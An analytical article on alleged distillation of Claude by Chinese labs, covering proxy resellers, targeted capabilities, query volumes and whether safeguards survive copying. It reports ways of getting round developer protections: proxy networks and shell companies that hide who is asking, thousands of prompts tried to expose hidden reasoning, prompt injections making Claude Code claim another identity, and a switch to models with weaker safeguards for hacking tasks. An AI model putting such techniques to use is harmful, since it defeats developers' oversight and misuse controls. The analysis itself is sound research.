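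A lab distilling through a cheap reseller therefore risks training on the wrong model's answers, although it could run the same kinds of tests as the academics. Requests that a reseller diverts to a cheaper model never reach Anthropic, so they would be missing from Anthropic's counts even if the lab believed it was collecting Claude's answers.

### Whether resellers keep and sell the conversations

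A proxy has to read a request to forward it. The customer's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which opens a new one to the developer, so the full text of every prompt and answer passes through the proxy's server in readable form. The operator need only save that text to disk to keep a copy. The customer would see no sign of this, so Wu and colleagues list storage among the risks that their tests cannot detect.

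In one experiment, router operators, or someone with access to their systems, used credentials that passed through the routers. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) studied routers by sending a coding agent's traffic through them with credentials planted as bait, including 28 paid routers bought on Taobao and other shopping sites and 400 free ones. Crosley, in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, reports that 17 of the free routers later used a planted Amazon cloud credential, and that one router emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. Stealing credentials is a different business from selling transcripts, however, and the 17 routers were about 4% of the free ones.

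The evidence that transcripts are sold is mostly testimony. According to Qian, several Chinese developers have said publicly that cheap access merely attracts customers and that the real profit comes from the logs. Logs of coding work would be useful to a distiller because they contain real problems, long sequences of tool use and some sign of whether the result worked. Qian also found datasets of Claude's reasoning, with no clear origin, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. These could have come from a reseller's logs or from someone's own account. Qian concludes that systematic harvesting and sale "remains unverified", which fits the evidence better than the article's later claim that users' data "demonstrably" enters downstream markets.

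In September, Anthropic wrote that proxy operators often save exchanges without their users' knowledge. It accused SenseTime of buying transcripts but did not name a vendor or publish a sample. If the allegation is correct, a lab can obtain Claude's answers without opening an account, and Anthropic's logs would show only the original customers' activity.

The case that MiniMax's alleged shell company exists to harvest conversations is weaker. Anthropic relied partly on the company's list of models, which includes none from China, not even MiniMax's own. But a reseller interested only in profit might offer the same list, because customers in China cannot easily buy American models elsewhere. The hidden ownership is suspicious, but a Chinese company reselling Claude against Anthropic's rules would want to hide its ownership anyway. To show that harvesting was the purpose, Anthropic would need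 evidence that the shell company kept the conversations and passed them to MiniMax, and it has published nothing on either point.

### One account, many customers

When a request arrives through a proxy, the developer sees the proxy's account and internet address rather than those of the person or company that wrote the request.

Suppose a reseller has 1,000 accounts and its software picks one at random for each request. In one month a lab sends 100,000 requests and all the other customers together send 400,000. Each account then carries about 500 requests, of which about 100 are the lab's. If the developer recognises the lab's requests and lists every account on which they appear, it will list all 1,000, though the lab opened none of them. The list would be nearly as long if the lab had sent far less. With only 5,000 requests from the lab, the chance that a given account carried none of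 them is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{5000}\approx e^{-5}\approx 0.007,$$

so about 993 of the 1,000 accounts would still have carried at least one.

The count of exchanges also depends on the method. A developer that assigns whole accounts to the lab would report 500,000 exchanges in the first case, five times the true number. One that assigns individual requests could get close to 100,000, if it can tell the lab's requests from a student's. Anthropic has not explained which approach it used for its February totals. Its exact figure for Zhipu looks like a count of individual requests, and the fixed prompt that Alibaba added to each request would have allowed the same kind of count there.

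Real proxies may mix their customers' traffic less than this. Developers charge less for text that an account has recently sent, and Qian points out that switching accounts often loses this discount, so a reseller has some reason to keep each customer on one account for a while. A large customer might also rent a pool of accounts for its own use. Either arrangement would make a lab's traffic easier to isolate.

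Anthropic found that some accounts in the second pool Alibaba used were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It took this as a sign that different organisations often share the same proxy networks. Adding up the account figures for different labs may therefore count some accounts twice.

Moonshot also allegedly relayed requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude. For example, a programmer in Europe might choose a Kimi model through an ordinary routing service, which passes the request to Moonshot. Moonshot would forward it to a proxy network, which would send it to Claude from an account that appears to be in Singapore. Anthropic would then receive a genuine question from someone who did not know that Claude was answering, and would have to trace it back through the proxy to find that Moonshot had sent it.

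## Which capabilities the queries are said to have targeted

A developer can see what a lab asked its model to do, and Anthropic has described the requests from each lab. The type of request determines how the lab can use the reply in training. For example, a student model can be trained to imitate a worked solution, while a numerical grade can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning.

Anthropic wrote in February that all three campaigns it had found were aimed at agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. ("Agentic" describes work in which a model takes a series of actions towards a goal.) Its lists of targeted capabilities for Moonshot and MiniMax match that description, but its list for DeepSeek mentions none of these capabilities.

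### DeepSeek

The DeepSeek campaign was the smallest of the three, at just over 150,000 exchanges. Anthropic reports that it covered reasoning on many kinds of task, grading against a rubric, and rewriting answers to politically sensitive questions.

To collect reasoning, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the thinking behind a completed response and write it out step by step. Each resulting record contains a question, reasoning and an answer, a format suited to supervised fine-tuning. But the reasoning is reconstructed, and people who already know the answer to a puzzle tend to leave out false starts when they explain it. Claude would probably do the same. A student model trained on such records would learn how a solution fits together but little about how to recover from a mistake.

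Grading requests produce a different kind of output. For example, the student model might draft two notices telling residents of a block of flats that their water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12, and the distiller might then ask Claude to grade both.

| Criterion | Points | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the day and the hours | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Advises residents to store some water | 2 | 0 | 2 |
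| Gives the reason | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives a phone number for questions | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stays under 80 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 5 |

Draft B meets four of the five criteria but says only "Tuesday morning", so it receives a reward of 0.5, compared with 0.7 for Draft A. The record consists of the task, the draft and the marks, and need not include any prose written by Claude. DeepSeek could use the marks directly as rewards, which is how Anthropic interprets the requests. It could also save many thousands of marks and train its own grader to predict them, after which it would no longer need Claude for grading. Many companies ask a strong model to mark their chatbot's answers as a routine quality check, so a single grading request looks unremarkable.

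The political requests were for Claude to write alternative answers that would pass Chinese censorship, on subjects such as dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Fine-tuning a student model on pairs of sensitive questions and safe answers would teach it to respond in the same way. If DeepSeek also kept a franker answer to each question, it could use both answers in preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek "likely" wanted its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. That seems right, although a Chinese company with a public chatbot could also want such answers just to show its users.

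According to Anthropic's September report, DeepSeek was also collecting coding work by July. It identified customers who used DeepSeek's models through coding harnesses (programs such as Claude Code and OpenCode that let a model read files and run commands) and relayed some of their requests to Claude Opus. Each relayed session could give DeepSeek a real programmer's problem and Claude's attempt to solve it, which are hard to get from invented tasks. DeepSeek also extracted reasoning that Claude would otherwise have summarised. This reasoning would be more useful than February's reconstructions because it should include Claude's failed attempts.

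The passages that reporters quoted from OpenAI's February memo don't name a particular skill. The Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times says the purpose was to train the next generation of R1. R1 is a reasoning model, so the obvious guess is that the queries targeted reasoning.

The September joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), gives a longer and more mundane list. It says DeepSeek extracted capabilities in legal work, coaching, question answering, and creative and occupational writing, along with agentic functions. If that is correct, DeepSeek wanted a good all-round assistant as much as a strong reasoner.

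The advisory's dates conflict with the models' release dates, however. It states that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also on the list, came out after mid-2025. Later versions of V3 could have drawn on some of the listed models, but the list cannot be right as written, so it is not a reliable guide to which models were used to train R1 or V3.

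### Moonshot AI

Anthropic's February list for Moonshot is the broadest of the three. It covers agentic reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, computer vision, and the development of agents that operate a computer.

When a customer gives Claude tools through the API, Claude writes an instruction such as "search this folder for the word invoice", and the customer's software typically carries it out and sends back the result. The distiller therefore has the whole sequence of instructions and results. In fine-tuning, the student model learns to predict the instructions but not the results, since those come from the computer. If software can check the task's outcome, the distiller can also reuse the task in reinforcement learning, where the student works out its own way to complete it.

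Computer use works similarly, with screenshots in place of text. To book a meeting room, the model receives a screenshot of the calendar page, replies with a click at a certain position, and then receives the next screenshot. Each record pairs a screenshot with an action. For other vision tasks, the distiller supplies an image, such as a bar chart, and keeps Claude's description of it or answer to a question about it. Both kinds of record suit fine-tuning. The booking task would also give a clear reward, since the booking either exists at the end or doesn't.

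Data analysis is the only target for which an approximate prompt has been published. Anthropic published the approximation after seeing the prompt repeatedly and at scale, but did not say which lab sent it. The prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and asks for insights supported by "complete and transparent reasoning". An ordinary analyst might well ask for that too, but a distiller has an extra reason to, because the explanation adds steps to the training data that a conclusion alone would leave out.

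In a later phase, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. According to the September report, it tried again using customers' requests that it had relayed to Claude, the vast majority of them to Opus. OpenAI, which linked people at Moonshot to parts of its own case, said the target was "protected reasoning" and did not name a subject such as coding or mathematics. Such reasoning could be used to fine-tune a model for almost any skill. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that Chinese labs, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, were seeking the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September.

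The agencies add mathematics and software engineering to Moonshot's list. They also claim that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train its Kimi K3 model. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement, in a report from the same month, that only one of the report's misuse cases involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos class. That case appears to be a largely unsuccessful attempt by Zhipu. The NSA, CISA and FBI may have evidence that Anthropic left out or did not have, but they do not present it in the advisory.

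The advisory's list of Moonshot's teacher models has other oddities. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI releases for anyone to use and build on. It also lists one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. These slips suggest that somebody compiled the list from mentions in documents or code without checking what each name meant, but they don't show that the accusation is false.

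### MiniMax and the new Claude model

Of the three labs, MiniMax is said to have targeted the narrowest set of capabilities, agentic coding and "tool use and orchestration", and to have sent by far the most queries. Orchestration here means choosing which tools to use and in what order. A record might show Claude running a program's tests, searching for the function that caused an error and fixing it. As with Moonshot's tool-use records, a developer could use the successful sessions for fine-tuning and the tasks and tests for reinforcement learning.

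Anthropic detected this campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax "pivoted within 24 hours" and moved nearly half its traffic to it. Anthropic did not name the model or give the date.

Switching to the new model takes little effort, since a distiller only has to change the model name in its requests. A distiller that discards failed solutions also has a good reason to switch quickly, because it has no training examples for the tasks the old model couldn't solve, and the new model may solve some of them. It doesn't need to resend the tasks the old model handled well, which might be why only half the traffic moved.

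The switch is good evidence that MiniMax wanted the best available answers and was not committed to one teacher model, which fits the October report about Astra. How unusual it was depends on how much other users' traffic moved that day, and Anthropic published no such comparison. Programmers like to try a new model as soon as it appears, and some coding tools change their default setting at launch. If 40% of ordinary coding traffic also moved within a day, MiniMax behaved like a typical heavy user, but if the usual share was 5%, its switch was striking.

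The NSA, CISA and FBI date MiniMax's activity to late 2025 and link it to the company's M2 model. Besides coding, they mention step-by-step reasoning, which was not on Anthropic's February list for MiniMax. They also say MiniMax used prompt injections, text slipped into a model's input to change its behaviour, to try to make Claude Code identify itself as a MiniMax product. The advisory doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a student model learns whatever identity appears in its training records, and MiniMax would be embarrassed if its model introduced itself as Claude.

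Some of the conduct described in the advisory isn't distillation. MiniMax engineers allegedly used Claude Code to write and analyse the company's own software, which would break Anthropic's regional rules. Such use produces software, and yields training data only if someone saves the sessions for that purpose.

### Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun

The requests Anthropic described in September covered more of the work of building a model. Alibaba sought the written-out reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on software engineering, long tasks, agentic tasks and kernel development, which here probably means writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Anthropic states that Alibaba turned the transcripts into data for supervised fine-tuning. Alibaba, Zhipu and Xiaomi also gave Claude jobs that a lab's own engineers and data workers would otherwise do.

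| Job given to Claude | Accused lab | What the lab would keep | Where it would be useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help build reinforcement learning environments | Alibaba | A simulated workspace with a task and a way to score it | Reinforcement learning |
| Clean up extracted reasoning | Zhipu | Traces in a consistent format | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Write tasks, solutions and tests | Zhipu | Problems that software can mark | Either stage |
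| Score and filter training data | Zhipu | A smaller, better dataset | Selecting data before training |
| Rebuild a programmer's working environment from a saved session | Xiaomi | A copy of the project in which a student can attempt the task | Reinforcement learning |
| Write both sides of a conversation between a developer and a model | Xiaomi | An invented request with its answer | Supervised fine-tuning |

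Xiaomi's reconstruction of working environments is perhaps the cleverest of these. A saved coding session is a fixed text, so the student model can learn from it only what one model did on one occasion. If Claude can infer from the session which files and programs the developer had, the lab can build a working copy and let the student attempt the same job hundreds of times, scoring each attempt. A single exchange with Claude can then support a great deal of training without further use of Claude.

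Several of these jobs fit the word "distillation" only loosely. A student model trained in an environment that Claude helped build, or on data that Claude merely sorted, is not imitating Claude's answers. Alibaba also used Claude for research on model architecture, where the useful output is an idea or code for the lab's engineers. Anthropic acknowledges this, and its headings for Alibaba and Zhipu list "AI R&D" separately. Its terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models whichever label applies. But these jobs should count differently from harvested reasoning in any estimate of how much of Claude ended up in Qwen or GLM.

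Zhipu also targeted hacking skills. Before releasing GLM 5.3, its researchers used public collections of software flaws to make capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Retrieving the text proves that the attempt worked, so these challenges suit reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning on successful solutions. Zhipu first tried Anthropic's Fable but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. It then had another American lab's top model solve the challenges and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers.

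The NSA, CISA and FBI describe more ordinary aims for some of the same companies. They write that in late 2025 Alibaba distilled capabilities in customer-service dialogue and image and character creation, as well as software engineering. StepFun, which Anthropic has not accused, allegedly used Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agentic functions of its Step 4 model.

Coding and agentic work come up most often across all these lists. They are what the labs' customers pay for, and automatic tests make them unusually easy to distil. The other main target was hidden reasoning. Anthropic says one unnamed lab tested more than 12,000 different requests to find which would expose Claude's reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the lab built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

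### Whether safeguards are lost in the copying

Anthropic argues that distillation is dangerous because the student model acquires Claude's abilities without its safeguards, and so could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. If the lab then releases the model's weights, nobody can recall them.

The claim about safeguards has changed over time. In February Anthropic wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain those safeguards". By September it said without qualification that safeguards "do not transfer". A month later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said that distilled models have "in practice, been released without proportionally robust safeguards", which describes what companies released but leaves open how distillation affected the safeguards. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, the White House's April memo says distillation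 campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's September claim, since a lab has no need to remove safeguards that did not transfer.

The term "safeguards" covers several things. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that leading American companies take a multi-layer approach to monitoring, detecting, preventing and reporting misuse, "with mixed success". Much of this happens outside the model. For example, Anthropic runs separate classifiers that block certain biology questions, and it bans accounts and asks some users for identification. A student model cannot learn these safeguards from Claude's answers, so Anthropic's September statement is correct about them, but it is equally true of a model that a lab trains entirely on its own data. Any lab that wants a classifier or a monitoring team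 has to provide one, and anyone who downloads a model's open weights can run it without either.

A model learns to refuse requests during training, and a student model can learn to do the same from the text of its refusals. Suppose a distiller sends Claude 100,000 programming tasks and Claude declines 50 of them as harmful. The distiller tests every answer, and the 50 refusals fail because they contain no working program, so the student is never trained on them. Any refusals the student later makes come from its own lab's safety training, which the new fine-tuning may also have weakened. If the distiller had also sent a few thousand dangerous requests and kept Claude's refusals, the student would have had examples of when to decline and how to word it. There is no obvious reason it would learn these less well than Python.

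DeepSeek's political requests suggest that a lab can use distillation to teach restraint. If Anthropic has interpreted them correctly, DeepSeek used Claude to write the cautious answers that it wanted its own model to give. None of the targets Anthropic lists suggests that any lab tried to copy Claude's caution about weapons or hacking, so it is fair to predict that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" that caution. Saying that safeguards "do not transfer" is too strong, because their loss would result from what the labs chose to copy rather than from distillation itself.

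The Zhipu case is the best evidence for Anthropic's worry. According to the September report, Zhipu's employees moved from Fable to Opus 4.6 and the other lab's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. If a lab chooses the model it distills this way and keeps only successful solutions, it ends up with hacking examples in which that model almost never refuses. The case also shows a safeguard working, since Fable's protections limited what Zhipu could collect.

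Anthropic also reports that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general problem-solving ability improves performance nearly everywhere. If this holds up, it matters more than the preceding claims. Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba seems to depend on the same idea. Lawfare reports that Anthropic warned in the letter of Chinese companies reaching "Mythos Preview-level" cyber capabilities sooner. Yet hacking is not among the targets Anthropic later listed for Alibaba, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos itself.

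Skills could plausibly spread this way, as they did when Hinton's small network recognised 3s without training on any, though that network had the teacher's full probabilities. But if a student model can gain skill in biology from exchanges about code, it might also pick up some of Claude's caution. Anthropic doesn't address this. It could reply that every coding transcript exercises reasoning while hardly any contains a refusal, so the student gets far more practice at reasoning than at refusing. That is a good argument, but it needs measurements to support it, and the September report gives neither the research design nor any numbers.

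The missing details matter for judging whether distillation removes safeguards. To show that it does, a researcher would have to measure how often a student model refuses dangerous requests before and after training on the teacher's answers, and compare it with a second copy trained on a similar amount of human-written code. If both copies became equally willing to help with dangerous requests, the cause would be fine-tuning on code in general, and keeping Claude's answers away from Chinese labs would not prevent the loss of safeguards.

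## How much the reported query volumes could teach a model

Anthropic's counts of exchanges are the most detailed public measure of how much text each lab took from Claude. A large count is good evidence that a lab collected data, but it takes experiments to find out whether that data could improve a model. It is even harder to determine how much of a released model's ability came from Claude, because the lab also trained the model on much other data.

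### The counts so far

In February Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the total and MiniMax for nearly four fifths. Lambert suspects in Interconnects that Anthropic's post listed DeepSeek first because Americans know its name.

The later counts are much larger. The first Alibaba figure below comes from Anthropic's June letter, as reported by Lawfare, and the rest come from Anthropic's September report.

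| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba (letter) | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba (report) | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

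The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Their totals are also slightly hard to reconcile. If the letter's daily average held from 1 May to 5 June, Alibaba sent about 23 million exchanges in those weeks and 128 million in the next eight, or 2.3 million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a daily peak of nearly 3 million, but Alibaba would have had to stay close to that peak for two months. Anthropic may instead have later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

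DeepSeek's July rate changes the picture most. At 860,000 exchanges a day, it would have matched its entire February count in about four hours.

### What an exchange contains

Anthropic has not defined "exchange". If it means one request and one reply, a conversation with ten replies counts as ten exchanges, and a coding agent's work on a single task counts as many more. Suppose Claude takes 40 steps to fix a bug. It starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 300 tokens that Claude writes and 700 tokens of results from the computer. Because the software resends the whole history with every request, Claude reads about 980,000 tokens in total, nearly all of them repeats, and writes 12,000. The distiller has made 40 exchanges and has one training record of about 45,000 tokens.

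If all of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges looked like this, they would amount to 325,000 sessions. Those sessions would contain 3.9 billion tokens counting only what Claude wrote, 14.6 billion counting all distinct text, or about 320 billion counting everything that passed through the API. Each is a defensible measure of how much data MiniMax collected, and the largest is over 80 times the smallest.

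Many exchanges also produce nothing a student model could imitate, because the reply is a grade or a solution that the distiller throws away. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of the 3 million exchanges it sent in ten days of June to clean up text it had already distilled, so a single training record may take several exchanges to produce. Lambert thinks this kind of processing is typical and that labs use many tokens to get a few good ones.

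An exchange can also provide more training material than its text, for example when Claude rebuilds a working environment in which a student model can practise. For these reasons, the counts are a poor guide to the number of training examples, which could be higher or lower.

### From exchanges to tokens and dollars

Suppose the average reply is 2,000 tokens long, or roughly 1,500 English words. February's 16 million exchanges then contain

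$$16{,}000{,}000\times 2{,}000 = 32\text{ billion tokens.}$$

At an illustrative price of $15 per million output tokens, they cost

$$32{,}000\times \$15=\$480{,}000.$$

DeepSeek's share comes to 300 million tokens and $4,500. The estimates are proportional to the assumed reply length, so the table also includes estimates for 300 tokens per reply, as in the coding session above, and for 10,000, as in replies with long reasoning.

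| Campaign | At 300 tokens | At 2,000 tokens | At 10,000 tokens | Cost at 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February count | 45 million | 300 million | 1.5 billion | $4,500 |
| Moonshot, February count | 1 billion | 6.8 billion | 34 billion | $102,000 |
| MiniMax, February count | 3.9 billion | 26 billion | 130 billion | $390,000 |
| DeepSeek, July | 3.6 billion | 24 billion | 121 billion | $363,000 |
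| Alibaba, May to July | 45 billion | 302 billion | 1.5 trillion | $4.5 million |

These costs exclude the text that Claude reads, which developers also charge for. In the coding session, that text is about 80 times longer than what Claude writes, so it could make up most of the bill even at a much lower price per token. But the resellers Qian described charge 70–90% less than the official rate, which would reduce $480,000 to between $48,000 and $144,000.

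Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated 150–400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. That seems high if it counts only what Claude wrote, because both labs allegedly sought agentic work, in which a typical reply is a few lines and a command. It is about right if it also counts the conversation history resent with each request, but a distiller gains nothing from storing the same text 40 times. The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI refers to "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests closer to a thousand tokens per exchange, though the phrase is loose and could cover a wide range. Lambert's total is best treated as an upper estimate.

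The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But at $15 per million tokens, 5 billion tokens would add only $75,000, or a little over 1%. The agencies' criticism is stronger if they mean what it would have cost DeepSeek to produce equally good data another way, but nobody has published an estimate of that.

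### How the volumes compare with training sets

DeepSeek reported pre-training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. February's 32 billion tokens are about 0.2% of that, and Alibaba's 302 billion are about 2%. Either amount is too little text to teach a model language and general knowledge.

Post-training sets are far smaller. *Lecture 7*, which accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, lists three that set the pattern for open research. Stanford's Alpaca (2023) had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, Ai2's Tülu 3 (2024) had about a million prompts and 500 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3 (2025), a collection of reasoning examples, had 1.2 million prompts and 10 billion tokens. For Olmo 3, Lambert's team at Ai2 used a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens, and he thinks ten times as much would have been reasonable.

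At 2,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's February total falls between Alpaca and Tülu 3 in size, while MiniMax's is larger than the Olmo 3 set. Even at 300 tokens per exchange, MiniMax would have had nearly eight times as much text as Tülu 3 contains. The larger campaigns were therefore big enough to supply most of a model's fine-tuning data, if the labs kept the text and it was of good quality.

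### What a few billion tokens can do

In the best-documented case, DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models in early 2025 on examples written by its own model, R1. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the data at 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens. The fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it scored 62.1%, compared with R1's 71.5%. Epoch AI estimates that training on R1's text improved performance on GPQA as much as several times more pre-training compute would have, and on the mathematics benchmark MATH as much as orders of magnitude more.

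DeepSeek described this experiment as ordinary fine-tuning on text. A note in the essay appears to be wrong that it used R1's full probabilities, which would make it a poor guide to what a lab can do through an API. However, DeepSeek did have R1's complete reasoning traces, while a lab distilling Claude has to extract Claude's traces by trickery or settle for summaries.

Smaller students did worse. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 83.9% on MATH but only 28.9% on AIME, little more than a third of its teacher's score. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes distillation as transferring capabilities "with minimal performance loss". That description fits the larger students' results on MATH, the easier test, but not the smallest student's result on AIME.

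Another 2025 model, s1, improved markedly at competition mathematics after training on just 1,000 carefully chosen reasoning examples. A thousand examples can hardly teach much mathematics, so they probably taught the model to reason at length with what it already knew. By that standard, 150,000 exchanges could be plenty for one narrow skill.

Results from 2026 are less encouraging for distillers. Hong and colleagues found that fine-tuning a small student model on a teacher's answers barely improved it, while having the teacher grade the student's own attempts helped far more. In an Interconnects podcast with Florian Brand, Lambert says the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The leading open reasoning dataset uses answers from QwQ-32B, an old Qwen model, and researchers who tried replacing it with much stronger models have struggled to get better students. He says he does not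 know whether full traces from Claude would make Olmo smarter.

Anthropic reports better results from its own research, in which distillation gave "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than the labs had harvested. This is the most relevant experiment anyone has mentioned, because the teacher was presumably Claude. But the campaigns in the September report range from 400,000 exchanges to 151 million, and Anthropic gives no scores and does not say which campaigns were larger than its experiment. That matters because every campaign in the report would be serious if 300,000 exchanges were enough, but only Alibaba's would be if it took 100 million.

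### Why Lambert thinks the effect is modest

In February Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He guessed that a small team had been experimenting without most of the company knowing. He wrote that Moonshot's and MiniMax's volumes "could meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, but he doubted that Claude's text was crucial to either lab.

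In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert concludes that distillation is "becoming less impactful", mainly because reinforcement learning now accounts for much more of a strong model's performance than it did two years ago. In reinforcement learning, the student model has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing power, and text from Claude cannot replace them. Lambert describes distilled text as the start of a long process. A lab fine-tunes on something like a million prompts with good answers, then generates and filters more data, and then runs reinforcement learning at length.

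*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and argues that Chinese labs could manage without distillation, which they use because it is cheaper and less trouble than managing people. Distilled text gives a model a "cold start", some initial skill for reinforcement learning to build on. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that a model can learn to reason without one, though the result was less efficient and a little odd. The essay also compares distillation to American labs' practice of paying experts, through firms such as Scale and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. It argues that Chinese labs could do the same if they had to, since China has plenty of experts too.

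A lab could try using Claude as the grader during reinforcement learning, but Lambert thinks this is impractical for the strongest models. In the podcast he recalls a large run with 20 to 40 million attempts. Grading each one with a model like Fable would be slow and extremely expensive, perhaps with no better result than the lab's own grader. The February disclosure was consistent with his view, since DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have graded less than 1% of such a run. The September figures are less so, because DeepSeek allegedly sent 12.1 million exchanges in a fortnight, and Alibaba's 151 million would cover several runs of that size. Anthropic hasn't said how many of these exchanges were for grading, and Lambert's objection about cost still stands, but a lab clearly can send enough requests.

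### The case that modest volumes matter a great deal

Reinforcement learning can also make a small amount of good data more valuable. Because the method has to favour some attempts over others, a task on which every attempt fails teaches the student nothing. Suppose it makes eight attempts at each task and succeeds once in a thousand tries. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-0.999^{8}\approx 0.8\%,$$

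and more than 99% of the tasks are wasted. If fine-tuning on a few thousand of Claude's solutions raises the success rate to 5%, the chance becomes

$$1-0.95^{8}\approx 34\%.$$

The lab still does nearly all of the training itself, but the distilled examples let it start. Lambert accepts a version of this argument, and expects distillation to help most when a lab enters a new domain where American models are far ahead. He gives the physics benchmark CritPt as an example.

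The Zyphra researcher replies that a lab can get started without a teacher model by sampling many attempts, fine-tuning on the best and repeating. The researcher argues that the real difficulties are building varied environments and scoring attempts reliably, which labs have to learn to do themselves. This argument was stronger in June, before Anthropic reported that Alibaba and Zhipu had used Claude for some of this work. Claude's help with such work may leave few tokens in any training set, so a token count would not capture it.

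Another reason to take small volumes seriously is that labs with less computing power need to get more from the chips they have. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Besides the R1 experiment, Epoch AI gives two examples of how distillation can help. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. OpenAI's small models are plausibly several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

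Epoch AI weakly concludes from this that distillation could make a lab's compute several times more effective across a broad range of skills, though probably not ten times. The evidence is loose because distillation was only one part of the Olmo 3 recipe, and OpenAI had full access to its own teacher models. Still, even a threefold gain would be worth far more to MiniMax than the few hundred thousand dollars its exchanges might have cost.

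### How much of a released model came from Claude

Nobody outside the labs has measured how much the reported query volumes could teach a model, and the way labs now build models makes this hard to define. In Interconnects, Lambert gives the example of a lab that uses a GPT model to write training data for a small program that turns PDFs into clean text. The program then processes an enormous number of documents, and the lab trains a new model from scratch on the output. The new model's training data may not include a single sentence written by GPT, but the model would have been worse without it.

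In published training recipes, several stages can follow training on another model's text. According to Interconnects, Zhipu's GLM-5 went through fine-tuning and then three rounds of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agentic work and general use. If Claude's text was used in the fine-tuning stage, the later rounds may have amplified its effect or removed much of it.

A lab could measure Claude's contribution by training two copies of a model, one with Claude's text and one with the same number of examples from a freely available open model, then putting both through every later stage and comparing their final scores. A comparison with no teacher would exaggerate the contribution, because a lab that lost access to Claude would use another model. Brand doubts that anyone will publish such a test, since a lab would have to reveal how it got the reasoning traces.

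The NSA, CISA and FBI nonetheless say that distillation is the "critical core" of how the six companies they name develop models. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a lab can get little from a huge campaign, and disguising the traffic well doesn't make the collected text more valuable. The agencies' claim that Fable 5 data went into Kimi K3 also conflicts with Lambert's view that Fable 5 appeared too late to have much effect on Kimi K3.

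Lambert and Brand argue that good models cannot owe everything to distillation. Anyone can collect text from GLM or Kimi K3, including their reasoning, because their weights are public. If fine-tuning on a strong model's text were enough, American companies building open models could have caught up with both by now, but they have not. This is a good argument against the view that Chinese labs merely copy. Distillation could still contribute substantially, because a lab with a strong base model and good reinforcement learning may gain more from the same text than a weaker lab would.

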